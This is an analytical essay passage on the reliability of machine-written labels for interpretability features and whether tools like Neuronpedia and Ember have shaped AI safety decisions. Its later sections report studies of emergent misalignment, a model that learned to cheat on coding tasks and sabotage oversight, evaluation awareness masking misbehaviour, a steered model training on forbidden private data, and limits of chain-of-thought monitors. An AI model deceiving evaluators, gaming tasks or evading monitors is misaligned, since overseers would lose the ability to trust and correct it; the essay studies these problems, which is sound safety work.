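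Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend also measuring word variety, the number of different words divided by the total, relative to unsteered answers to the same prompts. This measure caught the phrase repetition, but it doesn't replace the older rules, because with the three Qwen features at −1000, variety was 0.95 of normal while the rules flagged 30.6 per cent of the answers. The researchers chose the cut-offs for intact text by inspection and had nobody rate the answers, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. Neither measure detects factual errors, and Goodfire's pirate test showed that a fluent answer can be false.

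All three models are small. The Llama SAE was trained on the chat model it was applied to, but the other two were trained on base models, the versions before chat training.

### What a steering panel would have to show

Users could safely rely on a label for steering only if the panel also showed the feature's effects. The panel could start by showing two labels, one based on the examples that activate the feature and one based on the tokens it promotes. For the invented feature 9,207, the first might be "delays and cancellations in public transport" and the second "lateness in general". Neuronpedia already lists promoted tokens on its feature pages, but many users will read only the label.

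The panel would also need sample answers at several strengths in both directions. Neuronpedia's side-by-side view shows only one steered reply, so a user who tries a single setting could miss a change of voice that appears at another. A measure of word variety at each strength would help users see where the text starts to break down.

Some of the samples should come from tasks unrelated to the label, such as a recipe, instructions and a few factual questions. A developer who is reducing one kind of bias should also see the scores for other kinds, because the side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet appeared on topics the labels didn't mention.

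Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's search used 240 answers per feature, eight for each of six prompts at each of five strengths. At the speed they report for a laptop, generating these answers with a small model would take about 12 minutes. Testing all 16,384 features in a dictionary would require almost four million answers, so a site would probably have to run the test only when somebody opens the steering panel.

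If a user changes several features together, the panel would have to test that exact combination. This matters especially for Monitor's groups of neurons.

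## How label errors reach users and whether users catch them

Someone who steers with a mislabelled feature sees the model's reply straight away and may notice that it doesn't fit the label. Most other uses of labels give no such signal. Search results, summaries by AI assistants, attribution graphs and downloaded datasets look the same whether their labels are right or wrong.

### Searching for a rare concept

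Label errors spoil a search most when the concept is rare. Assume a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which 20 concern deception. Assume also that the explainer writes the label "deception" for 80 per cent of those 20 and, by mistake, for 0.5 per cent of the rest. A search for "deception" then returns:

20 × 0.80 = 16 features that concern deception

16,364 × 0.005 ≈ 82 features that don't

Only 16 of the 98 results, or 16 per cent, are right, although the explainer wrongly gave the label to just one in 200 unrelated features. An explainer that found all 20 deception features would raise the share to only 20 per cent. For half of the results to be right, the rate of false labels would have to fall to about one in 1,000.

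The 82 false results waste the user's time. Checking all 98 results would take 75 to 90 minutes at the speed of DECODE's experts. The four missing features are a bigger problem because nothing on the screen shows that they exist. A company that used labels to remove harmful features, as Goodfire may have done for Ember, would leave those four in place.

These rates are invented, but AxBench gives a real case of search leading to the wrong feature. When Wu and colleagues chose features by label, those features detected their concepts much less well than features chosen from the same dictionary using example texts.

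In one of Neuronpedia's dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled feature 26,583 "personality traits". A user asked GPT-5 mini for a second label, and it wrote that the feature responds to emotional states and evaluations between people, such as being belittled or trustworthy. Someone searching for features about trust would probably miss this one if it had only the first label.

### From many labels to one explanation

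An AI assistant that summarises labels adds a layer between the user and the evidence. DECODE has a simple version of this layer. It splits three explainers' labels for a feature into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and shows one representative phrase for each group. One expert in the study by Kim and colleagues could find no concept in the examples for feature 582, so they borrowed an idea from the representative phrase "careful examination of records". On rereading the examples, the expert found several that didn't match and rejected the labels.

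The expert caught this error because the 20 examples were on the same screen as the summary. To check a group's title, a Monitor user has to look at the examples for every neuron in the group. Dasdan and colleagues counted ethics labels in Monitor's output without checking individual labels. The best-known explanation from Monitor, that Llama treats 9.11 as a date or a Bible verse, also depends on neuron labels.

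Attribution graphs have a similar problem because one explanation may need many labels. Assume that an explanation needs ten labels, that each has an 85 per cent chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is

0.85^10 ≈ 0.20

or one in five. To give the whole explanation an even chance, each label would need to be right 93 per cent of the time.

Label errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same explainer usually writes all the labels in a graph. If its errors tend to occur together, the chance that all ten labels are right is better than one in five. But the graphs that do have errors will contain several wrong labels each, and those may seem to confirm one another. For example, an explainer that labels one arithmetic feature as bibliographic may do the same with the next, and the user will see a consistent but false story about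 citations.

Lin gives the example of a feature that was labelled "citation numbers" but in fact promoted the token 8. A label like that could lead users to a wrong explanation. Some errors do less harm. A graph that labels a feature "public transport delays" instead of "lateness" would still give roughly the right explanation.

### Labels in other people's datasets

Neuronpedia lets users download its data in bulk, collect features into lists and embed feature pages in other websites. A downloaded label does not update if the site later replaces it.

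AxBench is again the clearest documented case, because its concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels. If a label was wrong, the researchers tried to produce a concept with an SAE feature that didn't represent it, and the failure lowered the SAE's score. The rival methods learned the concept from texts written to match the label, so the error didn't affect them. Jørgensen and Hansen's better results with human-written tags suggest errors in the exported labels had made prompting's lead look larger than it was.

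Wrong labels could do more harm when they are used to justify a decision about a person. Schools and journals use detectors to flag essays and peer reviews that an AI may have written, but the most accurate detectors don't explain their results. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes one that explains each result by listing the labels of the SAE features that contributed most. The features come from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, and a simple classifier gives each one a weight for or against AI authorship.

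One feature that counts towards AI authorship is labelled "activates on the word 'potential'". It was active in 92,929 AI-written peer reviews and 15,012 human ones. If the feature really responded only to certain phrases containing that word, a teacher might give a student the wrong reason for an accusation, and the student would then defend the wrong part of the essay.

Dugan and colleagues try to prevent this by dropping every feature whose label scores below 0.7. To produce the score, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reads the label and predicts how strongly each of 50 texts activated the feature. The filter reduces accuracy only slightly with SAEs that they had trained further on suitable texts. On one test set unlike the training data, the detection score fell from 95.9 to 95.3 out of 100 with those SAEs, and from 94.2 to 88.2 with unmodified ones.

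The researchers also tested whether people could act on the labels, using Gemini in place of a person. Gemini rewrote each text to remove only what one label described. If the label was right, the detector's output should have changed by about as much as the feature had contributed. With the filter on, the correlation between the expected and actual changes was 0.80 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.41 to 0.62 for general text. It was slightly lower in every comparison without the filter. The labels clearly carry information, but Gemini wrote them, scored them and acted on them, so this test could miss any mistake that Gemini makes consistently.

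Labels that are too broad can also pass a high threshold, because the test texts may contain no near misses. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the labels into exact search patterns. About half of the patterns matched the feature's activity almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Other projects have taken fewer precautions. Dugan and colleagues list reward models, search systems and hallucination detectors that use every feature in an SAE, including those with no clear meaning. They add that two earlier studies of AI-written text did not check whether their feature descriptions were accurate.

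### Whether people question a display

Two experiments from the MIT Media Lab tested how members of the public use readings from inside a model. The researchers chose the traits, such as empathy and toxicity, and found each trait's direction by difference in means, comparing replies that showed the trait with replies that showed its opposite. They checked the readings against instructions written to produce each trait at a known level. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about machine-written labels, but they show how readily people accept the readings they are shown about a model.

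In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a circular chart of its predicted traits, while the others saw only definitions. Participants had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. For instance, they expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the model's activations indicated.

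The chart made no measurable difference, though it should have given people reasons to revise their instructions. People who had it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for people without it, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar traits. People with the chart still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

They also trusted their chatbots more afterwards, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (d = 0.46, just under half a standard deviation). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups, and final trust was the only significant result among ten questionnaire comparisons.

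If the chart raised trust, it may have done so even where its readings were poor. The hallucination reading followed the intended level only weakly (R² = 0.34, where 1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.73 or more for five of the other traits, but the chart displayed it in the same way. One participant did use the chart critically. This person asked for a truthful chatbot, saw that the chart showed little weight on truthfulness, and then received false information from the chatbot.

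The second experiment had 246 participants and a better-validated display of six traits. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had everyone chat with one chatbot for ten minutes without a display. For a second chatbot, participants got either no display, a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, or a chart that changed after every message. They rated the chatbot's traits before and after each chat, and the researchers calculated:

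error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

People with either chart had lower errors after the chat than people with none (d = −0.36), and errors were lower with the changing chart than with the fixed one (d = −0.32). People without a chart rated their ability to predict the model 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end of the study than at the start, while the ratings of people with a chart didn't rise significantly. The researchers think this suggests that charts temper overconfidence. That is plausible, but a significant rise in one group and not in the others doesn't establish that the groups differed.

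The score in the formula is the model's internal reading, which the changing chart also displayed. A participant who believed a wrong chart would therefore have counted as more accurate. The experiment shows that people can take in information from a display and combine it over a conversation, but it doesn't show that they would notice if the display were wrong.

Of the few participants Karny and colleagues describe in detail, two had charts that went out of date. One saw a fixed chart showing slight empathy, but the model's empathy score dropped to −0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1 after the conversation turned to personal finance. The participant noticed that the chatbot seemed "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The other participant used the fixed chart to guide their ratings and called the chatbot mildly sycophantic, although its score had been strongly on the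 honest side for 10 of 13 turns.

A third participant had the changing chart but preferred to judge the replies by reading them. This person found the chatbot very kind and gave it the maximum empathy rating of 1, while its internal empathy score averaged −0.38. The researchers count this as one of the larger errors in the study, but they also say the replies seemed supportive on the surface, so the reader may have been right and the display wrong. Independent ratings of the same replies could help settle this, since all the study's error measures use the model's internal scores.

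Researchers would have to plant wrong labels to find out whether users catch them. They could swap the labels of a few features on a copy of Neuronpedia, give users ordinary tasks, and count how often anyone noticed. Neuronpedia already works with the same lab, and on 15 October 2026 it announced a joint interface project called Drift Calibrator.

### Examples before labels

Kim and colleagues' three experts judged machine-written labels, and the order in which they read the material seems to have affected their judgements. Two looked at the activating examples first and formed their own idea of the feature. The third read the merged labels first and later reversed three judgements. For feature 10,361, this expert read "missing", looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and rejected the labels. A closer look showed that the labels were right, because the examples expressed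 the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted".

Reading the label first made the expert too strict, rather than too trusting as one might expect, because the expert searched for the label's wording instead of its meaning. Kim and colleagues recommend that interfaces show the evidence before the labels. This finding comes from only three features and one expert, but a site like Neuronpedia could make the change with almost no effort.

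*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for exploring models that sort texts into categories, such as news topics. It relies on examples instead of written labels. Users search for features through the model's behaviour, so a wrong label can't keep them from finding a feature. For example, they can look up which features are most often active when the model mistakes a science article for a business one.

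After a tutorial and some practice, five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability each spent 30 minutes exploring a news classifier with the tool. They gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100. Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure whether the students understood the features correctly. The students' main complaint was that the snippets were too short. When they pasted a snippet into the test box, the feature's activity sometimes changed, because words outside the snippet had affected it in the original text. Some students also doubted the quality of the SAEs because they couldn't find a meaning for certain features.

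Short examples can easily mislead, as one snippet in the paper shows. The feature activates most strongly on mentions of the Space Shuttle, and one example with weaker activation reads "like something from the uss enterprise". Kerrigan and colleagues take this to be the aircraft carrier, but it could just as well be the starship in *Star Trek*. A few more words of context would probably have settled the question.

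Raw examples therefore work best when users can open the full text with one click and test new sentences in a text box. They take longer to read than labels, so users can't rely on them alone when a search returns 98 features.

### Second opinions and warnings

An easier remedy is to show labels from several explainers. When they disagree, as they do on the page about personality traits, the user knows to look more closely. DECODE turns agreement into a score between 0 and 1. With three explainers, a phrase gets a weight of 0 if only one uses it, 0.5 if two do, and 1 if all three do.

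Users learn less when two models' labels for a feature agree than when they disagree. On Neuronpedia's page for feature 2,496 of a GPT-2 dictionary, the labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are both about personality. The labels could be right, or two models from the same company could have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also warn that explainers may share biases.

In the deception example, suppose the search returns a feature only if two explainers both labelled it "deception". The search then finds about 13 of the 20 real features, missing seven instead of four. If the explainers' errors are independent, fewer than one false result remains on average. If the second explainer repeats half of the first one's false labels, 41 false results remain and only about a quarter of the list is right.

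Neuronpedia warns that natural language autoencoders can confabulate, but users can't tell from a general warning like this which text to doubt. A score beside each label is more specific, though DECODE's three experts made little use of the scores they were shown. One ignored them, and another said the scores had hardly any influence. The third looked at them to confirm that labels were good and never changed a judgement because of them. When a score was worse than guessing, this expert reread the examples but found nothing new.

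The second MIT experiment used more noticeable alerts. After each message, a chat alert named the trait that had changed most, and the matching parts of the display pulsed. People with this version reported checking the display more often than people with the fixed chart (d = 0.68). The participant who gave the maximum empathy rating also saw the alerts but disregarded them. Because the experiment tested the alerts together with the changing chart, it can't show how much the alerts alone helped.

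### Expert review

Expert review is the most thorough remedy and the most expensive. Kim and colleagues used their reference set of 233 features to compare several ways of sorting features into DECODE's five categories:

| Who sorted the features | Agreement with the reference (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Nobody, label scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with software extending the judgements | 0.37 to 0.41 |
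| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement in the table came from replacing the software's guesses with human judgements, rather than from experts correcting one another. The reference set contains only features that at least one of the three experts had examined by hand, so combining all three replaced every software guess in that set, for a net gain of 158 correct answers. Majority voting, which is how the experts could correct one another, added only nine. The combined score doesn't apply to the other 16,000 or so features, which none of the experts had examined.

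Examining every feature isn't practical. The reference set took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, and at that speed one person would need about 14 working weeks to examine a dictionary of 16,384 features. Kim and colleagues suggest sending only uncertain or borderline features to extra experts. But if the label scores decide which features are uncertain, a wrong label with a high score will never reach an expert. DECODE's results show that such labels are common, since sorting by score alone accepted more than half of the features that had no clear meaning.

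It may be better to choose features for review by how much depends on them. Checking an explanation that relies on ten labels would take about 20 minutes, at two minutes per label. A school could ask for the same check on the few features behind an accusation before acting on it.

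## Whether the tools have influenced safety decisions

A decision to release a new model can depend far more heavily on a label than a search or a school essay does. No regulator, outside evaluator or AI developer appears to have cited Neuronpedia, Monitor or Ember as grounds for a safety decision. Some developers do use the same methods on their own models, with private dictionaries and labels, and have published some of their findings.

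People can mean very different things when they say that a method influenced safety work, so it helps to sort the cases on a scale:

| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Demonstration | Somebody showed the method working on a chosen case |
| 2. Research finding | A study used it to learn something about models |
| 3. Evidence in a system card | A developer reported the result among its safety tests of a particular model |
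| 4. Changed safeguard or training run | Somebody built, altered or stopped something because of the result |
| 5. Changed release decision | A developer delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of the result |

The public products are mostly at the first two levels. Goodfire's jailbreak rule and Monitor's repair of the 9.11 error are demonstrations, and the papers that used Neuronpedia report research findings.

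Level 5 requires that a different test result would have led to a different decision. This is hard to establish from outside because developers rarely say what they would have done otherwise.

### A planted fault

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes a test the company ran in 2025. A "red team" deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of those made productive use of interpretability tools.

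The exercise shows that the tools can help an investigation. Amodei doesn't say which teams had labelled features, or whether any team would have failed without them. His wording suggests that at least one team succeeded without much help from interpretability. Anthropic could test whether the features were needed by giving similar teams the same model, data and time, and letting only half of them see the features.

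The teams also knew there was a fault to find, and no release depended on the answer, so the exercise belongs at level 2. Amodei hoped interpretability would eventually provide a "brain scan" that would reveal most kinds of problem in a model, and thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable systems. The company aimed to use interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He advised governments not to require the scans yet, because it was unclear what companies should be required to do. That may partly explain why no regulator has relied on one.

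### OpenAI's persona features

OpenAI has studied whether features can reveal emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features. They ran the original model and the retrained one on the same 44 prompts and calculated for each feature:

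change = average activation after retraining − average activation before

The researchers took 1,000 features with large increases and steered the original model with each one. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent. Turning the same features down made the misaligned models behave better.

After selecting the ten features, Wang and colleagues interpreted them by reading activating examples and having OpenAI's o3 model write explanations. The feature with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Several others related to sarcasm. Two were labeled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", which don't indicate their effect, so searching the labels for anything like "misaligned" would have missed both. They found these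 two because they chose features by their effects, as Arad and colleagues recommend, so a wrong label couldn't have changed the list.

The toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the training domains examined. In models trained on different mixtures of good and bad data, the feature became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, although these models still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice data or 75 per cent of the code data was bad.

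Wang and colleagues present this as a way to detect problems earlier, but "earlier" here means only with less bad data. The study doesn't show that a model trained on 5 per cent bad data went on to misbehave, so an alarm set at that level would also go off for models that pass the test. A model they trained to cheat on coding tasks is better evidence. It scored 0 per cent on the main test, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it, and other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

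They proposed building an "early warning system" on such features, but acknowledged that they had studied an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, another model could recognise it easily, and they compared a model before and after a brief round of training. In a more realistic trial, they ignored the misalignment test and compared activations only on the training data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activations increased most. A person would still have to notice them among the 100. If the explainer had labelled the toxic persona "dialogue in fiction", a hurried reviewer could easily have missed it.

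Further training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused, and this repair didn't require features.

Other studies support the basic finding. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice, and links several of them to the model's role as a helpful assistant. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

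OpenAI's researchers have also tried a method that doesn't need a second model. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) had one model answer the same prompts repeatedly, paired its bad answers with its acceptable ones, and looked for features with a higher attribution in the bad answers. They did this for two faults, broad misalignment after training on inaccurate health information and a habit of endorsing users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature ranked first for both.

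GPT-5 described that feature's activating examples as "long-form political argumentation", but the text the model wrote under steering as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". This difference between what a feature responds to and what it does appeared in a developer's own safety research. Someone with only the first description would have little reason to suspect the feature when a model agreed too readily with its users.

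All of this work is at level 2. OpenAI's publications on persona features describe ways to find and explain a fault, but none reports a monitor in regular use.

### What OpenAI relied on for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 15 months after the proposal for an early-warning system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor that watches the released model for misaligned behaviour reads text from the user's input, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), its tool use and its output. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, but that term could also mean linear probes, which need neither a dictionary nor labels.

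Astra is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write them 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is less trustworthy if the model can change it on request, which is a good reason to look for alternatives.

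Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had a related problem. It found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing. Goodfire had named Apollo as one of Ember's first users, but for this evaluation Apollo used test scenarios and read the chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested how Astra behaved in simulations.

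OpenAI says it was confident enough to release Astra despite the decline in monitorability because its alignment evaluations showed that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch doesn't mention labelled features, though it stresses the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

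### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the awareness of being tested

Anthropic has gone further and reported feature evidence as part of a model's safety tests, which is level 3. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) addresses the same difficulty that Apollo later had with Astra. Sonnet 4.5 never took a misaligned action in 100 invented scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. But more than 80 per cent of the time it said that it might be in a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

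Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model taken during post-training, the later stage that shapes its behaviour as an assistant. It then compared an early snapshot with the finished model to see which features had become more active. On the misalignment tests, several of the largest increases were in features about fake or fictional content. Anthropic focused on four, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety".

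A language model wrote most of the dictionary's labels, but people replaced the labels of features they found especially interesting, including all four of these. Anthropic interpreted features by reading their activating examples and checking which output tokens they promoted. Its argument therefore doesn't depend on unchecked machine-written labels, which probably mainly helped people find features to examine.

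The researchers also had to choose which features to discuss. On the tests about financial crime, the feature that increased most was "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", and another near the top responded to colons in a data format. With so many features listed, somebody could find a plausible story among them, so the ranking alone is weak evidence that the model recognised tests.

In the next, stronger experiment, Anthropic suppressed each of the four features, along with six others related to fiction, fantasy, tests or simulation. It also suppressed four directions it had made without an SAE, by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on its opposite. One pair of prompts was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

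| What Anthropic suppressed | Mentions of being tested | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 80% | 0% |
| One feature or direction related to tests or fiction | Fell significantly every time | Mostly 0% to 5%, at most 8–9% |
| One of ten random features | Fell less | 0% |

The random features show that strong steering alone did not cause the misbehaviour. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature led the model to train a system on private user data marked "do not use", even as it acknowledged that this broke the rules.

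A comparison with the older Claude Sonnet 4 could have helped Anthropic decide whether to release Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios, so Sonnet 4.5 did no worse even when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* stresses this point and adds that the results don't suggest Sonnet 4.5 is secretly misaligned.

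The model might misbehave more than 8–9 per cent of the time in a situation that it took to be entirely real. Anthropic adjusted the steering strength by hand and had to stop before the text became incoherent, so the model may still have had some awareness that it was being tested.

The features were also only weakly related to the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic collected 1,000 answers from the early snapshot without steering it. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features was only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small but nonzero part of the variation.

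Labelled features probably weren't necessary for the main result. The directions made from pairs of prompts had similar effects, and suppressing one of them was enough to make the model misbehave in a scenario where it would normally refuse to delete incriminating files. Anthropic also had reason to investigate awareness of testing before it looked at any feature, because the model kept mentioning it. The SAE added a way to compare snapshots without anyone having to name a concept first. It also showed that features for "mystical" and often harmful AI personas became less active over training, a change the researchers might not have looked for. Anthropic considers this suggestive of a real improvement in alignment.

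Based on this work, Anthropic calls for more realistic tests and recommends examining a model's internals as a standard part of safety testing before release. It judged from the balance of all its alignment assessments that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy models yet released, and it doesn't say the release depended on the features.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic reports that it "experimented with" SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. That wording suggests a trial of the tools more than a test the model had to pass. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in this audit. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoders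 revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

NLAs can confabulate, so researchers need separate evidence before they accept an NLA's text, for example from a steering experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic seems to have used features more routinely with Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, describes an automatic system that searched transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It flagged those where a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included episodes of strategic manipulation, of bypassing security, and of breaking rules while features related to guilt were active.

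This is the closest any developer is known to have come to the early-warning system Wang and colleagues had in mind. However, if Anthropic calculated the percentile over the same transcripts, the threshold would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 transcripts for each feature, even in a training run with no problems. Someone has to read the flagged transcripts to tell which ones matter.

Reading them also shows which watched features have misleading labels, but it can't reveal a real manipulation feature that was left off the watch list because of a poor label.

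According to the same summary, Anthropic accepted that an activation verbalizer, the half of an NLA that writes descriptions, might confabulate. It still treated a concept as well supported if it came up consistently across many tokens. This is a sensible way to filter out random inventions, but it doesn't catch a mistake that the verbalizer makes every time.

The summary doesn't report that Anthropic changed the training run because of a flag, so the case stays at level 3. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, as saying that auditing was "starting to get really hard". He added that new techniques, such as interpretability, would be needed to keep up. He was well placed to judge the existing tools, and apparently didn't think they were enough.

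### Rakuten's detector of personal data

The one case at level 4 is commercial. Rakuten wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, co-written with Rakuten, describes the detector Rakuten put into service. Goodfire calls this the first known business use of SAEs as a safeguard for language models. The detector protects users' privacy but doesn't test whether a model is safe to release.

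A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside the main model. For every token, the detector takes the small model's activation h at layer 12 and computes:

z = TopK(W_enc h)

prediction = classifier(z)

Here z holds the strengths of 32,768 features, with all but the strongest set to zero. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicts whether the token belongs to a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

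This process used no labels, and the detector didn't use Ember's dictionary. The detector's SAE reads an earlier layer than Ember's and was trained on English and Japanese web text instead of chats. The detector is therefore evidence for SAEs, but not for machine-written labels or Ember's public interface.

Goodfire reports accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are personal data) with recall (the share of personal data that the detector finds):

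F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector scored 96 per cent. The same Llama model scored 51 per cent when Goodfire asked it directly to find the personal data. Larger models asked directly did about as well as the detector, but cost from 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) to 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much. Goodfire gives the lower figure as 15 times in a customer story about the same project.

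These savings come from reading a small model's activations, and an ordinary probe would bring them too. To protect customers, Rakuten and Goodfire trained the detectors on invented messages and then tested them on real ones. The evidence for the SAE itself is that SAE probes handled this change considerably better than probes on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues and Google DeepMind's team had found the opposite.

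Goodfire was surprised by this result and suggests several reasons for it. The real messages may have differed from the training data more than in earlier studies, its dictionary was small for the size of the model, and the detector classified single tokens instead of whole texts. Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama handles less well. When the languages were compared separately, the SAE probes had no advantage on English. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with Goodfire's staff, list personal data among the tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations, so the result may not carry over to other companies' data.

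Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama, as a simpler safeguard for the same job. DeBERTa matched the SAE detector's recall when a method had to mark exactly where each item started and ended, and had higher recall when marking half of an item's tokens was enough. This makes it a serious alternative, because Rakuten had said that missing personal data was the error it most wanted to avoid.

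Goodfire answers that probes are easier to extend. Once the small model is running, a company can add a detector for another kind of data at little cost. With DeBERTa, it would have to retrain the model or run a second copy. Goodfire also argues that interpretable features let a company check whether the detector has learned an accidental pattern. Labels could help with that check. Goodfire says that the features in the detector were very interpretable, but it has not reported the results.

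### Shared methods or no traceable effect

Defenders of the public tools can argue that the tools influence safety decisions indirectly, through shared methods and trained people. Neuronpedia offers SAE features, attribution graphs and NLAs, and Anthropic used all three methods in its assessment of Opus 4.6. A researcher who has learned to read attribution graphs on Gemma will need less training to read them on a closed model. Goodfire and Transluce are also due to place researchers inside OpenAI under the agreement announced in November, which may bring their methods closer to training decisions.

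At least one method did pass from a tool's maker to a developer's safety tests. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic used logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the differences between two versions of a model, and credited it to research published by Goodfire:

amplified scores = new scores + α × (new scores − old scores)

The scores are the ones each model gives to every possible next token, and a positive α makes the new model's peculiarities easier to see. When amplified in this way, Sonnet 4.5 more often mentioned being tested, and did so earlier in its answers. Goodfire, the company behind Ember, therefore contributed to the safety assessment of a major model. However, the method uses only the models' outputs, not features or labels, so the result reflects well on Goodfire's research but is not evidence for the idea behind Ember.

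Most other methods have passed from the developer to the public tools. Anthropic developed attribution graphs and NLAs, and had already used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 when Neuronpedia launched its public version, so these methods can't be credited to the public tools. It is more plausible that the tools have helped train researchers, but no published account describes someone who learned on Neuronpedia and went on to make a finding that changed a decision. An easy way to test this would be to ask auditors where they learned the methods and whether they first tried them on public tools.

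The available evidence better supports the second reading, that the public products have had no traceable effect on safety decisions. This is partly because all three tools were built for open models, so developers of closed models need to train their own dictionaries, and outsiders can't check the results. The lack of access also limits how far independent groups can use such tools to test what companies say about their models, which Transluce's founders hoped they could do.

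The tools may have influenced safety decisions without leaving public evidence. An engineer can look up a feature on Neuronpedia without citing it, and companies choose which of their internal tests to describe. An influence would be easiest to trace in open-weight models, because their developers, the businesses that deploy them and government evaluators could all inspect the same features, but no decision influenced by the tools is publicly known there either. The clearest documented case of evidence about SAEs changing an organisation's plans is Google DeepMind's decision to give fundamental research on them a lower priority.

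A developer could show how features influence its release decisions by announcing a rule before it runs the test. Before examining Sonnet 4.5, for instance, Anthropic could have said that it would delay the release if suppressing the test-related features raised the rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's 11 per cent. The model would then have passed that test with its result of 8–9 per cent, and readers of the system card would have known that a result above 11 per cent would have delayed the release.
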